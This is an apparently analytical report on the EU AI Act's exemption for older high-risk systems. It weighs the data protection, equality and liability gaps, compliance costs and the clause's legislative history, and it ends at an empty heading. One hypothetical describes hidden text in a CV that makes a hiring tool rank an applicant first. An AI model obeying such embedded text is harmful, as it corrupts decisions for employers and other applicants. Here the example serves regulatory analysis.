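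General-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 are not exempt. Their providers must comply by 2 August 2027, whether or not they change the models. They must document the model, publish a summary of its training content, have a copyright policy and tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do. In another version of its FAQ, the European Commission treats every version that one provider derives from the same large training run as a single model, so a version released in 2026 may still have until 2027. The firm behind an exempt hiring tool can then get documentation on the language model the tool uses, but the exemption doesn't require the firm to read it.

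The grace period for marking AI-generated content was even shorter. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to make their output detectable as artificial. The European Commission had proposed six months because building such a feature into an existing product is harder than into a new one, but lawmakers allowed four. Article 111(4), which sets this deadline, makes no exception for high-risk systems. If an exempt interview tool speaks to applicants in a synthetic voice, its provider should assume that the marking rule applies.

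### Does the rest of the Act fall away?

The exemption covers deployers as well as providers. The original German text used *Betreiber*, the German Act's word for deployers alone. In an official correction, the European Union (2025) replaced it with *Akteure*, meaning operators. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, still mentions only deployers in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, which also gives the old cut-off date, so the regulator may be following the uncorrected wording. The supermarket is exempt under either version.

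It's less clear what the supermarket is exempt from. Under Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to operators of older systems only after a significant change. Lawmakers made an express exception for the bans, which suggests that nothing else in the Act applies before such a change.

Recital 39 points to a narrower exemption. After a significant change, the provider must comply with all the provisions "applicable to high-risk AI systems", which implies that the exemption covered only those provisions. Rules for AI systems of any risk level would then still apply to an exempt system. *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte from before the final law, likewise describes an exemption from the duties for high-risk AI.

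One could go further and argue that only Chapter III falls away, because the cut-off depends on when that chapter applies. This is the weakest reading, since lawmakers wrote "this Regulation" and not "this chapter". The choice matters for several of the Act's protections:

| Rule | If the whole Act falls away | If only the high-risk rules do | If only Chapter III does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (Art. 27) | Gone | Gone | Gone |
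| Transparency (Art. 50) | Gone | Applies | Applies |
| Incident reports (Art. 73) | Gone | Gone | Applies |
| Powers over risky systems (Art. 79) | Disputed | Applies | Applies |
| Explanation of decisions (Art. 86) | Gone | Gone | Applies |

The fundamental rights impact assessment is in Chapter III, so it doesn't apply to exempt systems on any reading of the exemption. This spares a bank with an exempt credit-scoring system from doing one, but changes nothing for the supermarket, which never had to. Article 27 requires the assessment before first use, which may have been years ago for public bodies with older systems. But the 2030 deadline refers to all "requirements and obligations", so these bodies should expect to do one by then.

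Article 50 is the best argument against reading the exemption as removing the whole Act. Since 2 August 2026, providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that lawmakers didn't postpone this duty. Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026) reports that the Commission issued guidelines on it in July 2026.

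An existing chatbot that interviews job applicants would become high-risk and exempt on the same day, 2 December 2027, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. If the exemption covered the whole Act, the chatbot's provider would no longer have to tell applicants that they are talking to a machine, while the provider of an equally old customer-service chatbot would still have to tell its users. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have wanted the riskier product to have fewer duties.

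Guidance from a German government body supports keeping the duty. The IT-Planungsrat's *Prüfschema für die Übergangsregeln der KI-VO* (2025) rejects extending the exemption to older systems that aren't high-risk, because their duties are light enough to meet without disrupting the market. The duty to tell applicants that an interviewer is a chatbot is also that light. But Article 50 won't help applicants whom the CV tool ranks without any conversation.

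The duty to report incidents probably does not apply to exempt systems. Article 73 covers only providers of high-risk systems, who must report events such as deaths and breaches of fundamental rights law. If an exempt tool systematically rejected women, its provider would probably have no duty under the Act to tell anyone.

Article 79 lets authorities investigate any AI system they have reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They can order its operator to fix it or take it off the market. A provider could object that such an order applies the Act to an exempt operator. An authority could answer that the exemption limits what operators must do unprompted, not what authorities may do. The authority has the better case, but its investigation would mainly check compliance with the Act, and an exempt system has little to comply with. Article 82 allows orders against high-risk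 systems that comply but are still dangerous. It is an open question whether an exempt system "complies" in that sense.

The amended Article 77, in the Future of Life Institute's text, lets equality bodies obtain, through the market surveillance authority, documents that companies create or keep under the Act. But the provider of an exempt tool may never have created any. Recital 36 preserves any powers these bodies have under other laws to ask companies directly.

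The exemption probably removes the right to an explanation too. Article 86 lets people ask a deployer what role a high-risk Annex III system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and what the main elements of the decision were. Only an operator can provide this explanation, so in practice the right is an operator's duty, even if one could argue that it belongs to the person affected and so survives an exemption for operators.

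The exemption may even remove permission to use sensitive data to test for bias. A provider may need data on ethnicity to find out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, but the GDPR tightly restricts the use of such data. The Act's new Article 4a allows its use to detect bias, under strict conditions, in both high-risk and other systems. If none of the Act applied to an exempt hiring tool, its provider would have less freedom to test for bias than the developer of a film recommender. This is another reason to think that the exemption covers only the high-risk rules.

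No authority or court appears to have ruled on these points. None has had much occasion to, since there will be no exempt systems until December 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis of the original proposal, noted uncertainty about how the new dates would affect enforcement powers, and the final text doesn't resolve it.

### How much does data protection law cover?

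The GDPR covers personal data however old the software is, and the AI Act leaves it intact apart from a few special rules. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for breaches of people's rights, compared with 3% for most breaches of the AI Act's high-risk duties. Individuals can also complain or sue.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

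The Court of Justice's ruling in *SCHUFA* (2023) made it harder for an employer to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a recruiter approve whatever the software recommends. A German credit agency had scored how likely a woman was to repay, and a lender refused her a loan after receiving the score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

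The reasoning should apply to hiring in many cases. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, the CV tool ranks them and a recruiter reads only the top 30 applications. No human has considered the other 270, so the tool has arguably rejected them on its own. If the recruiter reads every CV and treats the rank as one factor among several, Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the check had used and how. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims that a full answer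 would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to an authority or court, which decides what she can see.

This right is close to the one in Article 86 of the AI Act. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, explains that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR gives no such right. But Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output, which are the decisions most likely to go unexplained when a system is exempt.

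Article 35 of the GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing, which usually includes ranking job applicants by software. The employer must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks to applicants and plan how to reduce them. If the remaining risk is high, the employer must consult the data protection authority. This assessment overlaps enough with the AI Act's own impact assessment that lawmakers now let deployers reuse parts of one in the other.

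The main weakness is that these duties fall on the employer, who may know little about how the tool works. A firm that sells software for customers to run themselves has few GDPR duties towards those customers' job applicants. If it hosts the tool, it must keep the data secure and help the employer comply, but it still doesn't have to measure the rankings' accuracy or test them for bias before sale.

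The EU's data protection authorities don't seem to regard the GDPR as a full substitute for the AI Act. According to Kennedys' summary of their joint opinion on the Commission's proposal, they warned about the combined effect of postponing the rules and extending the exemption. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

### Would the proposed changes to the GDPR weaken it?

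The Commission published a separate proposal to amend the GDPR on the same day it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules. The amendment would weaken Article 22 somewhat. At present, an employer that claims an automated rejection was "necessary" for entering into a contract faces the objection that a recruiter could have read the application. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be necessary even if a human could have made it. Applicants could still ask for human review afterwards.

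A proposed change to access requests could matter as much. It would let companies refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Rejected applicants often ask for their data because they suspect discrimination and want evidence. Employers could argue that using the right this way is an abuse, although a court might well disagree.

Under the proposed changes to impact assessments, a single EU list of the processing that requires an assessment would replace the national lists. The effect on hiring tools would depend on whether the list included them.

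### Can equality law catch a biased system?

EU law bans discrimination in employment on grounds of sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The ban covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. An employer that rejects too many women because of its software can't defend itself on the grounds that the software is exempt from the AI Act or that nobody intended the result.

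Discrimination is hard to prove. An applicant must establish facts that suggest it before the employer has to disprove it. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a Russian-born engineer without an interview and wouldn't tell her whether it had hired someone else. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that a court could take the company's refusal into account. The Court had already gone further in *Danfoss* (1989), holding that if women earned less on average under a pay system that nobody could understand, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. A court could apply the same reasoning to an opaque ranking tool, but the applicant would still need statistics on how the tool treats men and women.

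An exempt tool may lack both bias tests and the logs that could supply data for them. National equality bodies can help applicants. Two 2024 directives, which EU countries had to implement by June 2026, strengthen these bodies' powers to investigate and go to court. But equality law mostly works after harm has happened, and it targets the employer more than the software firm.

Equality law also has gaps outside employment. EU law bans race and sex discrimination in access to services such as credit, but it has no equally general ban on age or disability discrimination there, though many national laws include one. Equality law also doesn't help an applicant whom the tool rejects because it misread her CV, if the tool makes the same mistake with everyone.

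### What do product rules and liability add?

People affected by exempt Annex I systems have more protection than job applicants, because product law still applies to those systems. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, the maker of an AI diagnostic device must show that it is safe and performs as claimed, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties cover much of what the AI Act requires on risk and performance.

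Product law is weaker on risks specific to AI. Recital 37 of the amending regulation lists bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency among the risks that the AI Act covers, and describes the Act as complementing product law without duplicating it, which suggests that product law alone is not enough. Lawmakers accepted that it might be enough on particular points. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product rules already give equivalent protection, so that it can limit the matching duties under the Act. Its list will help show which protections exempt products lack.

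The General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers of consumer products without rules of their own to consider features that learn or change over time. It deals with health and safety and does not cover software sold only to employers.

The new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from software, and it expressly treats AI as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Unlike the exemption, it should apply to each unit separately, so a surgical robot supplied in 2029 would be covered even if the model dates from 2025. National courts enforce the directive and can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

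The exemption does take away one way for injured patients to establish a defect, though. Courts must also presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. A patient injured by an exempt robot can rely on a breach of medical device law, but not of the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

The directive will rarely help rejected applicants. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on its own. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some other claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

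### Who gets better protection from newer laws?

The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to implement, covers automated systems that assign work to delivery riders and other platform workers, monitor them or suspend their accounts. It applies regardless of when the platform started using the system. Platforms must tell workers how these systems affect them and review the effects at least every two years. Only a human may decide to close an account, and workers can demand an explanation and a review. Data protection and labour authorities enforce these rules.

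This law comes closer to the AI Act than any other here, and in some respects it's stricter. But it binds only platforms, so it doesn't cover the firms that build their software or an ordinary supermarket, and it requires no technical file or conformity assessment.

Since 20 November 2026, the EU's new consumer credit rules have also entitled people to an explanation and human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay. The exemption therefore leaves a smaller gap in protection for credit scoring than for hiring. For a hiring tool used by an ordinary private employer, the other laws compare with the Act's main duties as follows.

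| Duty under the AI Act | Does another law supply it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Partly: the employer's GDPR impact assessment | A duty on the provider |
| Check training data for bias | Partly: equality law penalises biased results | Testing before sale |
| Write technical documentation | Barely: GDPR records of data use | Design choices and test results |
| Keep automatic logs | No specific duty | A record of how the tool ranked people |
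| Give the employer instructions | Partly: a hosting provider must help with GDPR compliance | Accuracy figures and known weaknesses |
| Allow human oversight | Partly: GDPR, for solely automated decisions | Oversight when a recruiter formally decides |
| Be accurate, robust and secure | Partly: GDPR security and data accuracy | Reliable rankings |
| Pass a conformity assessment and register | No | Any check before sale, and a public record |
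| Report serious incidents | Partly: GDPR, for data breaches | Reports of biased or faulty rankings |
| Tell applicants about the AI | Partly: GDPR, for solely automated decisions | Notice when a recruiter formally decides |
| Explain decisions | Partly: GDPR, for solely automated decisions | Explanations when a recruiter formally decides |

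## How many systems could stay exempt, and will firms rush to market?

Nobody knows how many systems the exemption will cover. Providers don't have to tell anyone that they rely on it, so there is no register of these systems. The closest figures are a few estimates of how many AI systems are high-risk.

### How many high-risk systems are there?

Official calculations still start from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), which estimated that 5% to 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk. That estimate was based on the Commission's first draft of the Act, which lawmakers rewrote over the next three years.

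In March 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 real AI systems by risk in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. The systems came from a library of AI uses built in a project with the German economics ministry, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The organisation classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't decide on the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been anything from 18% to 58%.

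A much larger 2026 study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, covered 2,451 uses of AI collected from the websites and product materials of 628 German start-ups. A language model sorted the uses into the Act's risk levels, and legal experts reviewed the results. The researchers set aside 69 start-ups that they couldn't classify. Of the remaining 559, they judged 142 (25.4%) to be high-risk.

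The institute's study is compatible with the Commission's range of 5% to 15%, although the institute concludes that the range doesn't hold for German AI start-ups. The Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute counted firms and classed each one by its riskiest product, so a start-up with three harmless products and one CV-ranking tool counts as high-risk. The start-ups had about four uses each. If high-risk uses were spread among them at random, a quarter of the firms would have at least one when only about 7% of uses were high-risk. High-risk uses probably cluster in certain firms, which would push the share above 7%, but not necessarily above 15%.

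The study may also overstate the share because the researchers didn't consider whether a provider could use Article 6(3) to treat a listed use as not high-risk, and because they finished before lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component. Lawmakers narrowed it because, according to recital 7 of the amending regulation, the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk.

For the number of firms, the best official figure is in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to delay the rules. The calculation has four steps:

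1. The EU has about 1.65 million firms with ten or more employees.
2. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 13.5% of them use AI, which makes 222,750 firms.
3. The Commission assumes that a third of these also develop AI.
4. It assumes that 10% of the developers, the middle of its 2021 range, have a high-risk system.

The result is up to 7,425 firms. Replacing the 10% with the institute's 25.4% gives almost 19,000. Both figures leave out firms with fewer than ten employees and providers based outside the EU, which could supply much of the hiring software that European employers use. The same document's arithmetic isn't always reliable. It estimates that 1,250 companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms provide high-risk AI, but its stated assumptions give only about 520.

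AI use has also grown since then, with about 20% of firms using it in Eurostat's 2025 survey, which would raise the Commission's result to 11,000. These surveys are a poor measure of how many employers or banks use a *high-risk* system, since a firm that only drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts as an AI user. Large firms are far more likely to use AI (41% did in the figures the Commission used), and a large employer's hiring tool ranks more applicants than a small firm's. In the institute's sample, high-risk start-ups were concentrated in health, transport and human resources.

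At a reasonable guess, thousands of firms, perhaps a few tens of thousands, provide high-risk systems in the EU. Most of the systems they sell today will qualify for the exemption if they stay on the market, except those for public authorities, which must comply by 2030.

The European Commission didn't estimate the size of this group when it proposed moving the cut-off. It said in the proposal that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing in an impact assessment. Its staff did estimate that the delay would save €68 million to €204 million a year. They assumed, based on a survey of companies, that complying without technical standards would cost 34% more, so the estimate leaves out whatever newly exempt firms save by never complying.

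### How much does compliance cost?

In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (October 2026) attributed to the Commission a cost estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. The origin of that range is unclear, because Mills names no document and the range matches neither of the two conformity-assessment costs in the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which outside researchers wrote for the original proposal in 2021. Mills says the range covers systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules and that others cost more, so it would fit a surgical robot better than a hiring tool.

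The 2021 study is old, but its calculations are public. It estimated that a conformity assessment for a stand-alone system would cost €23,000. The provider would spend 150 hours on paperwork at €32 an hour, or €4,800, and pay an outside body €18,200 to review and test the system. If the AI was part of a product that an outside body already checked, the extra cost fell to €16,800. Under the final Act, the provider of a CV tool does the assessment itself, so it avoids the outside body's fee and mainly pays its own staff.

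Meeting the requirements costs more than proving that a system meets them. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, the study found that compliance costs an average of about €30,000 a year per AI product, or roughly 17% of what a firm invests in the product. This figure covers work on training data, records, instructions, human oversight and accuracy.

The largest cost is the quality management system, which a firm sets up once for all its products. A completely new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year, according to CEPS (2021), a reply defending the study's figures against critics. The reply stresses that only firms without a system would pay the full amount. Commission staff left this cost out of the official estimate because they thought most AI companies already had such a system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*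 (2021). That may be true of medical device makers, but it is less likely for a young firm that has only sold hiring software.

Critics think all these figures are too low. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that nobody could hire AI developers for €32 an hour, and most of the experts at the study's own workshop had said much the same. Industry groups, which were lobbying for lighter rules, quote much larger sums. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, claimed in May 2026 that moving machinery out of the Act's direct rules would save a typical smaller manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece on the industry side in The Parliament Magazine, puts the cost for a firm of 50 people at €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year after that. The appliedAI Institute quotes the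 2021 study's own total for a firm of that size as €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product.

So the exemption could save a small newcomer a few hundred thousand euros in its first year. A large firm that already has a quality management system, and needs it for its newer products anyway, might save only tens of thousands a year on each exempt system. These figures suggest that the incentive to rush depends at least as much on the provider as on the system's risk. Lagodinsky expected it to be strongest for the riskiest systems.

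### When would a rushed launch pay?

Suppose a firm of 50 people plans to launch its first CV tool in June 2028 and would have to hire four contractors for six months to finish by November 2027. At an invented rate of €10,000 a month each, the contractors would cost €240,000, about as much as the first year of compliance. Rushing would save the firm little or nothing in that year, but it would also avoid the yearly compliance costs that follow. If the launch were planned for January 2028 instead, a few weeks of overtime would be enough, and rushing would clearly save money.

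A firm needs only one real customer before the cut-off to qualify for the exemption, so launching early looks very easy. But it can't reserve an exemption for a product it hasn't built yet. The version it launches has to be close to the one it wants to sell for years, because a major redesign a few months later would end the exemption.

This means firms can rush only products that would have been ready within a few months of the deadline anyway. Providers of existing tools also have a reason to hurry, because a redesign finished before the cut-off doesn't end the exemption. Soares's article doesn't mention this incentive.

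Medical device makers are much less able to rush. They need a certificate under device law before they can sell most AI devices, and waiting for an outside body to issue it can take longer than writing the software. Submitting weak evidence to save time could also be expensive. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Cost-savings* (2025), a staff paper on reforming the device rules, notes that redoing a clinical investigation can cost more than €1 million. That is several times the estimated cost of complying with the AI Act.

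### Are firms bringing launches forward?

Firms have shown no public sign so far of rushing to market. No bank, HR software firm or device maker seems to have said in 2026 that it was launching a product early to qualify for the exemption.

Clancy (2026) reported in June, in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, that banks were pleased with the delay. They may want to rush systems into use, or they may just want more time to comply. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model can't easily rush it into use, because banking supervisors already expect banks to validate such models carefully.

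MedTech Europe (2026), the medical device makers' trade association, wrote in May that companies were already redirecting investment away from Europe because the device rules were costly and slow. Many device makers may also hope to escape the AI Act's direct requirements altogether. The Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from those requirements, as lawmakers later did with machinery. Consumer and health groups oppose this in a joint letter of July 2026, BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI embedded medical devices* (2026). If the proposal passes, device makers won't need the exemption, and the number of exempt Annex I systems will shrink even though none of those devices will have to comply with the Act's high-risk rules.

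Advisers disagree about what to do with the extra time. While the cut-off was still uncertain, the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions told firms to launch early. In May, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) told clients to start working towards compliance at once, because auditing systems and writing documentation would take most of the remaining eighteen months. The companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) struggled more with the overlap between the Act and other EU laws, such as those on medical devices and financial services, which suggests that the Act itself isn't most firms' biggest worry.

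Investors weren't avoiding high-risk start-ups. In funding data from July 2024, the appliedAI Institute found that high-risk start-ups had raised €7.2 million on average, against €5.7 million for low-risk ones. A few very well-funded firms pull both averages up. The rules were also still two years away then, so investors may not have been thinking about them.

None of this is strong evidence against a rush. A firm that hurried a product out to avoid safety rules probably wouldn't announce it, and in December 2026 it is too early for most firms to have started rushing. If firms are rushing, far more hiring and credit-scoring products than usual should appear in October and November 2027, followed by a dip in early 2028.

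Even without a rush, many new high-risk systems will probably reach the market before the cut-off. According to the institute, nearly one in three German start-ups was building generative AI in 2025, and the number doing so had grown by 130% in a year. About one in eight of the generative AI start-ups in its risk study was high-risk.

### What speaks against relying on the exemption?

Customers may demand compliance even where the law doesn't require it. Mills reports that software contracts increasingly contain promises about AI compliance, but cites no contract or survey. The claim is plausible for large employers and banks, whose lawyers will ask every supplier the same questions. From 2028, the provider of an exempt CV tool will compete with rivals that can show buyers a conformity assessment and an entry in the EU database.

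But some customers will prefer the exempt tool because it spares them the deployer's duties under the Act and may be cheaper, since its provider never paid for compliance. Buyers worried about lawsuits still have a reason to choose the compliant product.

Liability does little to deter providers of hiring tools, because discrimination claims mostly target the employer. The employer could still try to recover its losses from the provider, and might refuse to buy again without proof of testing. Liability is a stronger deterrent for makers of medical devices, because injured patients can bring claims against them.

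The prospect of a redesign is probably the strongest reason not to rush to market. If a provider expects to replace its ranking model in 2029, the exemption only postpones the cost of compliance, and the provider would then have to reconstruct documentation that it could have written more cheaply during development. If an exempt tool has a 30% chance each year of being redesigned or withdrawn, it will stay exempt for a little over three years on average. At €30,000 a year, its provider avoids about €100,000 in running costs. If the chance is 10% a year, the average is ten years and the saving is about €300,000.

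### How fast would exempt systems disappear?

The same reasoning gives a simple model of the whole group. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the numbers that go into it. Let *c* be the share of exempt systems that providers redesign significantly or withdraw each year. After *t* years, the share still exempt is

(1 − *c*)^*t*

At *c* = 30%, 17% of the systems are still exempt after five years. At *c* = 10%, 59% are.

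This counts products, but what matters to applicants is how many employers use them. Because an exempt product can keep winning customers, suppose that use of each surviving one grows by a share *g* every year. Exempt use, compared with its level at the cut-off, is then

(1 − *c*)^*t* × (1 + *g*)^*t*

| Lost each year (*c*) | Sales growth (*g*) | Exempt use after 5 years | Exempt use after 10 years |
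|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 17% | 3% |
| 30% | 15% | 34% | 11% |
| 10% | 0% | 59% | 35% |
| 10% | 15% | 119% | 141% |

In the last row, two-fifths of the exempt products are gone after five years, but people encounter exempt AI 19% more often than at the start. At *c* = 10%, exempt use grows whenever sales of the surviving products rise by more than about 11% a year. At *c* = 30%, sales would have to rise by more than about 43% a year, and few old products could grow that fast.

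Exempt products can gain users while losing market share. If the whole market for high-risk AI grows by 25% a year and nearly everything in use at the cut-off is exempt, exempt products in the last row would make up about 39% of use after five years, even though more people would be using them than before. That result is much more alarming to someone concerned about the number of people affected than to someone concerned about the exempt share.

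The model uses the same *c* for every product, so it underestimates how long the exemption would last. If half the systems have a *c* of 10% and the other half 30%, the average is 20%, and the formula gives 11% still exempt after ten years. Calculating the two halves separately gives 19%, because the fast-changing products lose the exemption early and most of those left are the slower-changing ones.

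But *c* and *g* are probably linked. A provider that hasn't improved its hiring tool since 2027 will struggle to sell 15% more of it every year against newer rivals, unless it is much cheaper. The last row is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

Release notes would be the best evidence for *c*. A researcher could sample hiring, credit and medical products, list every change over the past five years, and count how many changed the underlying model, the purpose or the degree of human control. The count would be provisional until the Commission publishes its guidelines on what makes a change substantial. Device regulators already have some relevant data. In their paper on the device rules, the European Commission's staff assumed that manufacturers prepare 5,500 packages of clinical evidence a year, most of them for changes to existing devices. This suggests that devices change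 often, but it doesn't show how often the AI inside them changes.

To estimate *g*, a researcher would need the number of customers per product over time, which providers rarely publish. Surveys of employers and banks could fill the gap if they covered which product each firm uses and when it started using it, as well as whether it uses AI.

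## Why was the exemption kept, and what would narrow it?

The Commission put the exemption in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, five years before the delay. Lawmakers have kept it in every version since, although they have changed who it covers and what ends it. In 2026, Spain asked for an end date but didn't insist on one.

### How did the clause change before 2024?

In the 2021 proposal, the exemption was Article 83. It covered high-risk systems already on the market unless their "design or intended purpose" changed significantly. It had no special rule for public authorities, so a welfare office could have kept using an unchanged system indefinitely.

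The Council's position of December 2022 left the exemption largely unchanged. In June 2023, the Parliament proposed that a "substantial modification", a term the Act defines, should end the exemption. It also proposed that systems for public authorities should have to comply within two years of the Act's entry into force.

The Parliament got its public-sector rule in the final negotiations, but with six years instead of two, hence the August 2030 deadline. The article kept the Commission's phrase "significant changes". Recital 177 treats that phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which looks like a compromise between the institutions. The negotiators also took "intended purpose" out of the article and left it only in the recital, so it's unclear whether a provider would lose the exemption by selling an old CV tool for choosing whom to dismiss.

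| Version | Cut-off | What ends the exemption | Systems for public authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Start of the Act's application | Significant change in design or purpose | No special rule |
| Council, 2022 | Same | Same | No special rule |
| Parliament, 2023 | Same | Substantial modification | Comply within two years of entry into force |
| AI Act, 2024 | 2 August 2026 | Significant change in design | Comply by 2 August 2030 |
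| Amending regulation, 2026 | Start of the high-risk rules, on the better reading | Same | Same |

### What did lawmakers do with it in 2026?

The later cut-off exempts more individual products, although the high-risk categories, such as hiring tools, stay the same. When the European Commission proposed the change, it told lawmakers that its amendments would not affect "the scope of the regulated AI systems" and so would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights. That is true only of the categories. The Commission didn't carry out an impact assessment, which might have shown that more products would be exempt. Niestadt (2026) points out in the European Parliament's briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the EU institutions have agreed to prepare one for such initiatives "as a general rule".

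Spain raised the problem in February 2026, when it asked that every exempt system, public or private, be made to comply by 2 August 2030, even if its design never changed. The request appears in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which compiles comments from 21 governments. Spain argued that these systems would otherwise be "devoid of effective regulatory oversight". That is an exaggeration, because data protection and equality law still apply, but Soares reported essentially the same argument two months later.

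Spain called the change highly desirable but not a red line. No other government in the compilation commented on that paragraph. At least six commented on the next paragraph, about marking AI-generated content, which Poland called its first priority. The law does not include Spain's end date.

Lack of time may partly explain why the exemption was kept. Finland warned that complicating the talks would push adoption closer to August 2026, when the old rules would start. But its main example of a complication was new bans, and the negotiators found time to add one that Spain had also proposed. It's more likely that few governments saw the exemption as a problem.

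The Parliament didn't amend the paragraph on high-risk systems either, and nobody reopened it after the May deal. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes between that deal and the final law were mainly technical.

In the February draft, the clause's cut-off was the date of application of Chapter III "and corresponding obligations". Lawmakers later removed those three words, making it less clear that the cut-off is the day the high-risk duties start.

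### How good is the case for the exemption?

The reasons for the exemption in recital 177 include legal certainty and time to adapt. The German AI Association, which represents more than 580 small firms, start-ups and entrepreneurs, adds others in its *Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It argues that making providers bring old systems into line would add costs "with no corresponding safety benefit" and defeat the expectations of firms that invested in good faith. It also thinks a redesign is the right point to apply the rules, because the provider is then changing the product anyway.

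The best argument for the exemption is that it lets organizations keep using systems they already rely on. Suppose a small lender uses a scoring formula whose provider has gone out of business. If the formula had to comply, nobody would be left to document or assess it, and the lender might have to stop using it. Its staff might then judge applicants by instinct, which could be more biased than the formula. Critics of the exemption rarely discuss this risk.

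The claim about safety is weaker. The association describes older systems as "built and assessed under entirely different rules". That fits a surgical robot, but nobody had to assess a hiring tool before selling it. A first bias test could well reveal a problem worth fixing. The argument about good faith is also weak for a tool launched in 2027, three years after the Act's publication.

The association also praises the 2030 deadline for public-sector systems as "a clear endpoint without disrupting ongoing deployments". If ministries can meet that deadline without disruption, many supermarkets probably can too. The association could reply that a small provider with only private customers has less money than a ministry's supplier, but that would justify a later deadline or a cheaper procedure for small firms rather than a permanent exemption.

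### What have the data protection authorities objected to?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the exemption from the start. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) argued that existing systems did not need a longer exemption because companies would already have two years between the Act's entry into force and its application. They wanted those systems to meet all the requirements after an implementation phase.

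The authorities also found the phrase "significant changes" unclear. The Commission had said in a recital that an assessed system needs a new assessment after any change that "may affect the compliance" of the system. This threshold was lower, and the authorities wanted a similar one for older high-risk systems.

Their most original point was that a system can become riskier without anyone changing it. They wanted new outside threats, such as cyberattacks, and well-founded consumer complaints to end the exemption too. Suppose applicants discover in 2029 that hidden text in a CV makes the exempt CV tool rank them first. The rankings are now unreliable, but the tool stays exempt because its design is the same. Providers could fairly object that they can't predict what strangers will discover, so they would never know how long their exemption would last. Lawmakers could meet that objection by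 keeping the exemption but requiring the provider to fix the flaw.

The EDPB and EDPS took a milder position when they returned to the subject in *Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They noted that the later cut-off would let more systems qualify for the exemption, recalled their earlier objection and said they were "sincerely concerned" about fundamental rights. But they accepted that some reasons for the delay were at least partly objective, and they didn't ask for an end date again. Lawmakers mention the opinion in the last recital of the amending regulation but don't answer its point about the exemption.

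Civil society groups mostly focused on other parts of the package. Niestadt describes a public letter from November 2025 against reopening the EU's digital laws at all, and another from February 2026 against scrapping a registration duty. BEUC was an exception, but it opposed the longer grace period in April, after the Parliament and the Council had settled their positions.

### Did lobbying keep the exemption in the law?

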